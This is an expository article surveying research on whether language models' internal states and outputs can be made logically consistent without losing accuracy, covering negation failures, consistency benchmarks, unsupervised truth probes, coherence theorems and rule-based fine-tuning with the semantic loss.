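# Can a language model's internal states be made logically consistent without making it less accurate?

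## What consistency inside a model means, and how its cost is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It is logically consistent to the extent that its answers respect the logical relations between statements. It should not accept both a claim and its negation, and if it accepts that an albatross is a bird and that every bird is an animal, it should accept that an albatross is an animal. Models break these rules even on facts they get right. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that LLaMa-2 70b, a model Meta released in 2023, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?"

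The fault found in the 2023 model persists in newer ones. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight newer models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted only cases where the model had answered the plain question correctly. The models gave the same answer again ("Madrid") in 37 to 71% of those cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, which is when excluding it ought to be easiest.

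One response is to change the model internally to make the numbers it computes logically consistent. Whether this works, and what else it breaks, depends on which numbers are made consistent.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. An attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector it received. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state,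 or activation.

The prediction depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer. From it the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The program picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and starts again. The answer to a yes-or-no question depends almost entirely on the logit margin, m = z_YES − z_NO. If the program always picks the higher-scoring word, the answer flips when m crosses zero, and a margin of 0.1 produces the same "yes" as a margin of 10.

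Researchers can intervene in this process at three places. The first is the weights, the numbers set in training that determine what each layer computes. Consistency training adjusts them so that the model's outputs or activations agree across related prompts. The second is the activations. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes a hidden state while the model runs, typically by adding a direction *v* to it, h′ = h + αv, where the steering strength α sets how far the state moves. The third is decoding, the step that picks tokens. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a stated rule, whatever the layers have computed. Researchers can also read hidden states without changing them, using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recover some property such as truth. They can make the probe's readings logically consistent without changing the model.

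Yoon and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They took questions on which the model had handled negation correctly and subtracted the hidden state for the plain question from the hidden state for the negated one. The differences pointed in nearly the same direction across unrelated subjects, with an average cosine similarity to their mean of 0.853 at layer 22 (1 would mean the same direction). When they subtracted this shared direction around layer 25, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. So the hidden state carries something like a negation signal, and changing it can change the output, though it did so in fewer than half of the cases.

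### Three meanings of internal consistency

The simplest meaning of consistency is invariance, where the model's answers or activations stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. For example, "Is Paris in France?" and "Is France where Paris is?" should lead to similar hidden states. Deciding which changes are irrelevant is hard, because adding "not" barely changes the wording but should reverse the answer. A method that pulls similar-looking prompts together can therefore pull a claim towards its negation.

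Coherence is a stronger requirement. It means that the truth values or probabilities read from a model, either from its output or from its activations through a probe, are consistent with one another. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1. If A implies B, then p(A) should not exceed p(B).

Neither coherence nor invariance to paraphrase implies the other. A model that assigns 0.7 to every sentence is perfectly invariant but incoherent, because its probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 1.4. If a model instead gives a claim and its negation 0.9 and 0.1 in one wording, and 0.2 and 0.8 in another, it is coherent each time but not invariant. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared the two kinds of error in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. For every model, the failure to sum to 1 was larger than the sensitivity to paraphrase, with and without supporting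 evidence in the prompt.

A model can also satisfy some measures of coherence trivially. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) analyses a common one, which scores a violation as max(0, p(A) + p(not A) − 1). A model that assigns 0.1 to a claim and 0.1 to its negation scores zero, the best possible result, because the formula penalises only sums above 1. A training method could therefore minimise this score by making the model assign low probabilities to every claim and its negation.

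The third and most ambitious meaning is that the model represents logical form separately from subject matter. "All cats are mammals; Tom is a cat; so Tom is a mammal" has the same form as an argument about invented creatures with invented properties. A model that represented the form separately could judge the second argument as reliably as the first, and could recognise that an argument is valid even when its conclusion is false. The negation signal in Gemma looks like a small part of such a representation, since it points in the same direction whatever the question is about. The later layers use this signal less logically. Yoon and colleagues found that they weaken the retrieval of the original answer and promote an answer the model favours from the same category, such as Paris among capitals, but their effect does not reliably depend on which answer the question rules out. When the favoured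 answer is also the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

For an internal representation to count as a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein ask that it be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. If the model does not use the representation, making it more logically consistent will not change the answers users see.

### Accuracy without consistency

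A benchmark score can reveal contradictions only if the benchmark includes more than one version of the same question. Gu and Chen (2026) built such a test in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* and ran it on several frontier models in April 2026. It has 350 question families, fifty in each of seven areas of logic. Each family contains a base question and four reformulations, each made by applying one known transformation. In one family, the premises are that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, and the base question is whether the ground is wet. The correct answer is yes, and it stays yes when the question becomes whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. It changes to no when the question becomes whether the ground is not wet. A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly.

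OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the families while GPT-5.4-mini passed 60.3%.

Some of that gap is arithmetic, since a model that got each question right 98.9% of the time, independently, would pass only about 94.6% of families of five. The measure also mixes consistency with accuracy, because a pass requires right answers and a model that gave the same wrong answer five times would count as inconsistent. Neither point comes close to explaining 60.3%. Errors were also more common when a rewrite changed the logical form of the question. GPT-5.4-mini held up on 98.7% of rewrites that only changed the grammar from active to passive, on 84.6% of double negations and on 72.4% of contrapositives, which replace "if P then Q" with "if not Q then not P".

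Turning on the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, had mixed effects. GPT-5.4-mini went from passing 60.3% of families to 85.4%, but slipped from 98.9% to 96.0% on base questions. GPT-5.4 fell to 92.9% on base questions and stayed at 86.6% of families, though that unchanged total included two large changes. It rose from 50% to 94% of families on nested negations, but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", which were no harder than the rest. It fell because it had begun to answer "Cannot be determined", which it did on 119 of 250 questions, all wrongly, compared with 5 without reasoning. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging. Without the fifty "all" and "some" families, reasoning raises GPT-5.4 from 85.7% to 97.7%, so it helps with most of this logic. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, passed 96.9% of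 families and scored 98.6% on base questions, so improving one score need not lower the other.

Wording tests of this sort can overstate the problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions of the form "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", but 17.5% when "incorrect" and "invalid" were replaced with "not correct" and "not valid". The paper points out that English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite a yes, so at least part of the drop concerns English usage rather than logic. A contradiction can also come from the form of the reply. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examined a known tendency of models to say yes both when asked whether they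 approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it, or no to both. Across ten frontier models, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface form, such as a preference for a particular answer word. Changing what the model computes about the action would be the wrong fix for those biases.

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (September 2026), Richardson, Anderson and colleagues found that larger models are less consistent on some measures. They treated each next-token prediction as a proposition ("dog" is a valid way to complete "A Golden Retriever is a ...") and computed how much probability the model gives to combinations that satisfy a logical rule. Their score is the share of examples on which the model satisfies the rule better than chance would. On implications such as "whatever is a dog is a mammal", the scores of Google's Gemma 3 models fell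 from 79.7% at 270 million parameters to 45.2% at 12 billion. Scores on chains of two such facts fell from 81.0% to 40.4%, and scores on negation stayed under 20% at every size. The Llama and Qwen families showed the same broad decline on implications and chains.

Larger models put more probability on the specific word, "dog", and less on the general one, "mammal", which counts as violating the rule. This is less alarming because a person who completes the sentence with "dog" has not denied that the animal is a mammal. Richardson and colleagues warn against reading the result as worse reasoning. The result also comes from base models of at most 14 billion parameters, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The low negation scores are harder to dismiss.

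The newest figures for frontier models are much better, at least for probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models in October 2026 on the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z)P(X|z). One item asks for the probability that a factory will close, given reports from several newspapers. In separate calls, the model estimates how likely one newspaper is to be careful or careless, and how likely the closure is in each case. If the model is coherent, its direct answer should equal the sum calculated from these estimates. With the correct values, the sum is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. On average, the direct answers of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol differed from the sum of its own estimates by 1.5 percentage points, and those of Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. The models passed almost all the simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of the alternatives sum to 1.

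Each item has an exact answer, so Potash could score coherence and accuracy separately. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the sum of their parts by 0.08 in log-odds and from the truth by 0.34, so its probabilities were much closer to each other than to the facts. (Some of the 0.34 reflects how the model translates words like "usually" into numbers.) Within every model, larger incoherence went with larger error, so incoherence is useful for detecting errors, but it is a poor guide to correcting them. The sum of the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39 to 49% of items, depending on the model. Replacing each direct answer with that sum would have made every model consistent on this test, but would have moved its answers away from the truth more often than towards it.

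### Three ways to measure the cost

Any repair can change a model's performance on something other than its target. These side effects matter most here on ordinary inputs, which the method was not built for and on which the model should behave as before.

Researchers usually check for lost accuracy by rerunning general benchmarks. The best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, which leaves little room to distinguish between strong models. This matters less for small open models, which score well below that. A more serious weakness is that an average score can hide a lot, as Yoon and colleagues' attempt to fix Gemma 3 12B's failures with negation shows. They trained the model in four ways. Their own method, ALiT, amplifies the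 change in logits that "not" already causes until some other answer beats the original, by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence. The other three were standard techniques: supervised fine-tuning on example answers; unlikelihood training, which penalises the unwanted answer; and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training | Answer changes under negation (%) | New answer is of the right kind (%) | Diversity of answers (%) | Average of four general benchmarks (%) |
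|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.14 | 99.71 | 90.90 | 78.04 |
| ALiT | 96.55 | 99.86 | 86.54 | 77.68 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.84 | 100.00 | 8.03 | 76.98 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 | 53.97 | 75.21 | 77.95 |
| DPO | 100.00 | 42.76 | 73.61 | 77.36 |

The last column shows little harm from any of the four methods, but it misses damage to the answers themselves. After DPO, more than half of the changed answers were no longer the right kind of thing. For example, a question asking for a city might get an answer that isn't a city. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave a few stock replies to almost everything. Unlikelihood training is one of the two methods that ruined the answers, even though it has the best benchmark average of the four.

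Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) Σ_j log p(w_j | earlier tokens) )

and lower is better. It needs no questions or answer key, and it catches the gross damage that steering can do, when a model starts to repeat itself or produce word salad. It is nearly blind to a single decisive word. Suppose that in a passage of 1,000 tokens the probability of one crucial "not" drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The average changes by about 0.002, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.02. Perplexity also scores only the words that actually occur in the text. Richardson and colleagues show that likelihood, the quantity underneath it, amounts to the single demand that each observed word be a valid continuation. It places no direct demand on how the model's prediction in one context should relate to its prediction in a contradictory one, and those relations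 are what consistency consists of.

The third measure compares the model's answers to each question before and after the intervention, and counts those that went from right to wrong. If the intervention corrects 60 answers out of 1,000 but makes 50 right answers wrong, accuracy rises by one percentage point, which hides the 50 new errors. Of the three measures, this is the closest to what a user would notice, and it is probably the one to ask for first in medicine or law.

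Counting spoiled answers works only on questions with a known correct answer that the model got right before the intervention. Gemma 3 12B started with only 21.9% of the plain factual questions right in Yoon and colleagues' main test set, so most of that set could not register any damage. The count also misses changes too small to flip an answer, such as a logit margin that shrinks from 5 to 0.1. And some answers change for reasons unrelated to the intervention. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two sources of such drift, variation between runs of an identical prompt and sensitivity to details that should not matter. Potash encountered the second kind and asked a subset of questions in three wordings. Two models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average incoherence of 0.26 in log-odds, but after Potash subtracted the noise from rewording, 0.11 remained for GLM and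 0.28 for Gemini. A count of spoiled answers needs the same kind of control, which is the number of right answers the unmodified model loses when someone runs it again.

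## Imposing logic on what is read from hidden states

The least invasive approach imposes logic only on the probe that reads the hidden states, so the model's answers don't change. They can improve only if someone uses the probe to choose among them. The risk is that the probe's outputs are logically consistent but wrong, or that they track something other than truth.

### Finding truth by its logic

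In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to identify what a model takes to be true without giving the probe any right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the idea that truth satisfies logical rules that few other features of a text do.

The method starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the two texts is true. The model processes both, and the method saves the hidden state of the last token in each. The most obvious difference between the two states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the method subtracts from each state the average over all texts with the same ending. A linear probe then turns each adjusted state φ(x) into a number between 0 and 1:

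p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training has to find θ and b. It does so by minimising the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two readings sum to 1, so a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would minimize it. The second term is zero when at least one reading is 0, so a probe that outputs 0 for everything would minimize it. The sum of the two terms penalizes both probes. It is 0.25 for readings of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 for readings of 0 and 0, and only 0.0025 for readings of 0.95 and 0.05. To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and outputs yes if the result is above 0.5.

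The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since a probe that got every question backwards could have an equally low loss. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which uses a little of the label information the method was meant to do without.

The tests covered six models and ten datasets. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the datasets), CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made half of them yes. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the models' answers.

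The consistency loss added only about one percentage point to accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried a method without it, which takes the difference between the two hidden states in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and sorts the questions by which side they fall on. This method scored 70.1%, so most of the accuracy came from writing each question out both ways.

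### Other things that obey the same logic

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. For any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two readings always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, their minimum. A second theorem covers trained probes. Replacing both readings with one minus their value reverses the probe's verdict on any chosen question, and a symmetrical version of the loss stays the same.

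These theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50%, the level of random guessing. Many of the CCS probes predicted with 100% accuracy which word the prompt contained. A probe trained on the correct answers still worked well, so the hidden states still contained the information about the review.

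Adding an opinion to a prompt is more realistic than adding random words to the end, because prompts often contain opinions. When the researchers added a sentence with a randomly chosen view from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her view instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt never gave Alice's answer to the question at hand, but showed examples of her sorting texts by topic. She sorted them correctly unless the topic was a company, when she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's answer on companies, even though all the probes were identical except for their random starting values.

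The evidence that the probes detect Alice's opinion is weaker than the evidence that they fail to detect the truth. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result in the first Alice experiment by detecting whether "positive" or "negative" occurs twice in the prompt. In an instruction-tuned T5 model, the effect was clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

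*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to the subtraction step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS then treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more logic, such as rules for "and" and "if", would be enough to fix this, because the beliefs of a simulated character can obey those rules too. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few such sets of beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues reply that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people is useful for predicting internet text, which is what the model is trained to do. They seem to be right that logic alone can rule out inconsistent readings but can't choose between two consistent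 ones.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

Researchers can make that choice by giving the probe correct answers, but the probe may then learn something that works only for one kind of sentence. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. A probe that has learned truth should rank "Madrid is not in France" above "Madrid is not in Spain", while one that ignores "not" would rank them the other way round and get an AUROC below 0.5.

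The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned 70B model. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier attributed such failures to the probes, but Bao and colleagues attribute them to the models, because four different kinds of probe gave nearly the same results on the stronger models.

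However, an AUROC of 0.51 counted as success, so "six of six" means only that the probes did better than chance on every topic, not that they were reliable. The eight models also came from two generations of one family, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of newer training. A control experiment is more convincing. When the researchers replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, the AUROC on animal statements dropped from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the truth direction came from the model's training and not from the probe.

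Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter answers to trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B produced 20 answers to each question, and 55.29% of all the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were right. The filter therefore removed about 35% of the wrong answers, but a user would also lose about 7% of the right ones, even though the model itself had not changed.

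### A verifier with three logical rules

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, extended CCS beyond yes-or-no questions. Their system, LOVER, is a verifier, a program that scores candidate solutions so that a user gets the best one. The model writes several solutions to a problem. LOVER adds "This is a true answer." and "This is a false answer." to each, and a small neural network reads the hidden states of both versions. Nobody tells the network which solutions are right. It trains on three rules:

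- The readings for the "true" and "false" versions of a solution must sum to 1, and one of them must be low, as in CCS.
- Solutions that reach the same final answer must get the same reading.
- Exactly one of the different final answers must be right.

The third rule mattered most. Without it, the network tended to give 1 to every "true" version and 0 to every "false" version. Such readings are perfectly consistent but don't show which solution is right. This is a case of Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem, where the property h is always 1.

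The table gives average accuracy over four datasets, two in mathematics and two in general knowledge. The simplest baseline is a majority vote among the solutions. Another, CoT-Decoding, weights each solution by the gap in probability between its answer and the model's next most likely one. LOVER can either pick the solution with the highest score or add up the scores of all solutions that share an answer, as in a weighted vote. The last column gives the accuracy of the same network when it is trained on correct answers.

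| Model | Majority vote (%) | CoT-Decoding (%) | LOVER, highest score (%) | LOVER, weighted vote (%) | Trained on right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.1 | 50.7 | 48.4 | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.6 | 61.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

The weighted vote beat the majority vote for every model, by 3.3 points on average, and came close to the network trained on right answers. But when LOVER used the scores alone, it did worse than a majority vote, so the scores are useful only as a supplement to counting votes. The gain shrank from 4.5 points for the weakest model to 1.6 for the strongest. All three models are far smaller than the best models of late 2026, and this trend gives little reason to expect a large gain on those.

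LOVER was slightly less accurate than the majority vote in one of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, scoring 82.75% against 83.41% with Qwen on HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues report only net accuracy, so it is unclear how many right answers LOVER replaced with wrong ones in the other eleven.

On six tasks unlike its training data, LOVER with Mistral beat the majority vote by 9.2 points on average, but it beat CoT-Decoding, which uses no logical rules, by only 1.1. Part of the 9.2-point gap probably comes from the format of the answers. On Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no questions, the majority vote scored 25.6%, well below guessing. The scoring required an exact match, so it probably rejected many answers for their form.

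### What coherence guarantees

In one precise sense, making probabilities coherent always makes them more accurate. This result, the accuracy-dominance theorem, goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who worked with squared error. The philosopher James Joyce later used it to argue that rational degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved it for a broad class of penalties in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*.

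A scoring rule is a penalty that depends on the probability someone gave to a statement and on whether the statement turned out to be true. It is proper if a person who believes a probability p always expects the lowest penalty from announcing exactly p. Squared error is proper. Absolute error is not: someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 from saying 0.6, but only 0.47 from saying 0.65. For any continuous proper scoring rule, the theorem makes two claims:

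- For every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty, whatever the facts turn out to be.
- No other set of probabilities does at least as well as a given coherent set whatever the facts turn out to be.

Suppose that a probe gives 0.8 to a claim A and 0.5 to not-A. These sum to 1.3, which is 0.3 too much. The nearest coherent pair takes 0.15 from each and gives 0.65 and 0.35. If A is true, the summed squared error was

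(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.29

and it becomes 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245. If A is false, it was 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89 and becomes 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845. The error falls by 0.045 in both cases.

The reason is geometric. The two readings are the coordinates of a point in a square. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if it is false, and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. Moving the point to the nearest place on that line brings it closer to both corners. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to each corner falls by the square of the distance moved, here 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. The proof by Predd and colleagues uses the same idea for more statements and other penalties.

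CCS already makes this correction by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.65, which is the nearest coherent value.

The nearest coherent pair depends on the penalty. The logarithmic penalty is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, and under it the nearest coherent pair is about 0.667 and 0.333. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which there is exactly one nearest coherent set. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that similar results hold even when the total penalty is not a simple sum over the statements.

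The theorem's guarantee holds for moving to the nearest coherent set of numbers, which usually means changing all of them a little. It is therefore compatible with Potash's finding that replacing a model's direct answer with the sum of its parts more often moved it away from the truth, because that replacement changes only one number to fit the others. In the example, lowering only the first reading gives 0.5 and 0.5, which is coherent, but if A is true, the error rises from 0.29 to 0.5.

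### How far the readings are from coherent

The size of the guaranteed improvement depends on how incoherent the readings were. In September 2026, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad measured this incoherence in twelve open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters (*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*). Their probe divides probability among "true", "false" and "neither", where "neither" is meant for claims about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." For pairs of statements x and P, they compared the readings for x, P and the sentence "Given x, P."

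In the three-valued logic they used, the combined sentence is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise it has the same value as P. It can therefore be true only when P is true, so its probability of being true should never exceed P's. The test also includes three similar inequalities. At most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four inequalities in any combination of model and subject.

Most of the violations were small. The nine probabilities in a typical pair had to move by a root-mean-square average of 1.5 percentage points to reach the nearest coherent set for city locations, 5.2 for medicine uses and 6.2 for word definitions. By the same geometry as before, the summed squared error must fall by at least nine times the square of these distances, which is about 0.002 for cities and 0.035 for definitions on a scale that runs up to 6. The guaranteed improvement for a typical pair is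 therefore small, though the actual improvement could be larger.

Some of this near-coherence may come from the probe rather than the model. Dies and colleagues trained the probe for combined sentences on 6,750 examples they had labelled with the same three-valued logic. A simpler probe gave less coherent readings.

### Better probabilities and worse answers

Total error can fall even when the error on one reading rises. In the example with 0.8 and 0.5, suppose that A is true. The squared error on not-A falls from 0.25 to 0.1225, but the squared error on A rises from 0.04 to 0.1225, so someone who asked only about A would get a less accurate probability.

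Yes-or-no answers can also get worse. Suppose the probe gives 0.6 to A and 0.7 to not-A, and accepts any statement above 0.5. It accepts both, so one answer is right. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55. If A is true, the summed squared error falls from 0.65 to 0.605, as the theorem guarantees, but the probe now rejects A and accepts not-A, so both answers are wrong. If A is false, both answers become right. The correction removes the contradiction by accepting only the statement with the higher reading, so it raises accuracy only if that statement is true more often than not. Dies and colleagues similarly warn that even a small correction could change their own measure, which counts how often a probability stays above a threshold.

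Coherent probabilities also don't guarantee consistent yes-or-no answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains this with a lottery. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every statement with a probability above 50% will believe that each ticket will lose. These beliefs can't all be true, but 99 of them are. Dropping some of them to restore consistency would usually mean giving up true beliefs.

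The theorem also assumes that the rules are correct. If the soup is lukewarm, "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" are both false. Suppose a probe rightly gives each a probability of 0.1, but a program treats them as negations of each other and moves both to 0.5. The total squared error then rises from 0.02 to 0.5. LOVER's third rule has a similar flaw, because it assumes that one of the model's solutions is right. When Wang and colleagues tested a Qwen model on school mathematics problems, it produced at least one right answer in ten attempts on only about 90% of them. On the rest, the rule forces the verifier to favour a wrong answer.

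Even with correct rules, the correction changes a claim's reading only if a rule links that claim to others and their readings violate the rule. Readings of 0.9 for a false claim and 0.1 for its negation are already coherent, so the correction leaves this confident error in place.

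## Fine-tuning on logical rules

Training on logical rules adjusts a model's weights to make its answers obey the rules, whereas correcting a probe's readings leaves the answers unchanged. Calanzone and colleagues trained models this way and call them LoCo-LMs (logically consistent language models). They report no loss of fluency and large gains in consistency on simple facts for the rules they trained on, but their tables also show several drawbacks.

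### From a rule to a loss

Training a model on a logical rule requires turning the rule into a loss. LoCo-LMs use the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defined this loss for neural networks in general.

Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. The training program asks the model about each statement in a separate prompt ("Is a daffodil a flower?") and treats the probability of an affirmative answer as the probability that the statement is true. Call these probabilities *a* for "flower" and *b* for "mortal". Of the four combinations of true and false, the rule forbids only one, where the daffodil is a flower but not mortal. If the two answers are independent, the rule holds with probability

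Pr(rule) = ab + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a(1 − b)

and the loss is L = −ln Pr(rule). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the probability is 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.64 and the loss is 0.446. If training raises *b* to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.094.

The same method works for any rule built from "and", "or", "not" and "if". The number of combinations of true and false doubles with each extra statement, but a compiler can turn the rule into a compact formula that avoids listing them all. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds in Calanzone and colleagues' main experiment.

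Every quantity in this loss is an output probability. Training changes the hidden states only because they depend on the weights it adjusts, and the loss doesn't require any logical relation between the hidden states for "flower" and "mortal". Calanzone and colleagues didn't check whether training produced one. Training on outputs can change what the layers encode. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) used probes to show that the middle and late layers encoded the model's upcoming choice much more strongly after fine-tuning than before. That change was a side effect of the training, whereas other methods train activations directly to match.

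Minimizing the semantic loss also pushes a model past coherence toward certainty. Consider the rule that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is already coherent, but the formula treats the two answers as independent, so the probability that exactly one is true comes out as 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The loss is 0.545, and it approaches zero only as the model becomes certain of one or the other. If 0.7 was the right degree of confidence, training makes the model overconfident. The accuracy-dominance theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only moves from incoherent probabilities to coherent ones. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what the model learns. Their consistency scores count yes-or-no answers, so they wouldn't detect this overconfidence.

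### Obeying a rule by denying its premise

Lowering *a* also reduces the loss in the daffodil example. If *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while *b* stays at 0.6, the rule holds with probability 0.92 and the loss is 0.083, slightly lower than if *b* were raised to 0.9. But the model would then satisfy the rule by giving a low probability to the statement that a daffodil is a flower.

The slopes of the loss determine which way training pulls harder:

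∂L/∂a = (1 − b) / (1 − a(1 − b))

∂L/∂b = −a / (1 − a(1 − b))

At 0.9 and 0.6 the slopes are 0.625 and −1.406, so the stronger pull is towards accepting "mortal". If the model instead gives "flower" 0.6 and "mortal" 0.1, the loss is 0.777 and the slopes are 1.957 and −1.304, so the stronger pull is towards denying "flower". This happens whenever *a* and *b* sum to less than 1. Training moves the logit margins behind these probabilities. The same condition holds for the margins, but in this example the pull on "flower" is then four times as strong as the pull on "mortal", rather than 1.5 times. This is an awkward property because a model most needs the rule when it wrongly doubts the conclusion and is unsure of the premise.

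Researchers call this shortcut satisfaction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the training data and supplied a rule instead: if an image turned upside down is a nine, the image is a six. When trained without the rule, the network satisfied it on 27.4% of sixes. When trained with the semantic loss, it satisfied the rule on 97.0% of sixes but still never recognised one. It had learned that an upside-down six isn't a nine, so the rule didn't require it to classify the image as a six. Its overall accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.5%, and its accuracy on a second collection of digits fell from 75.4% to 48.7%.

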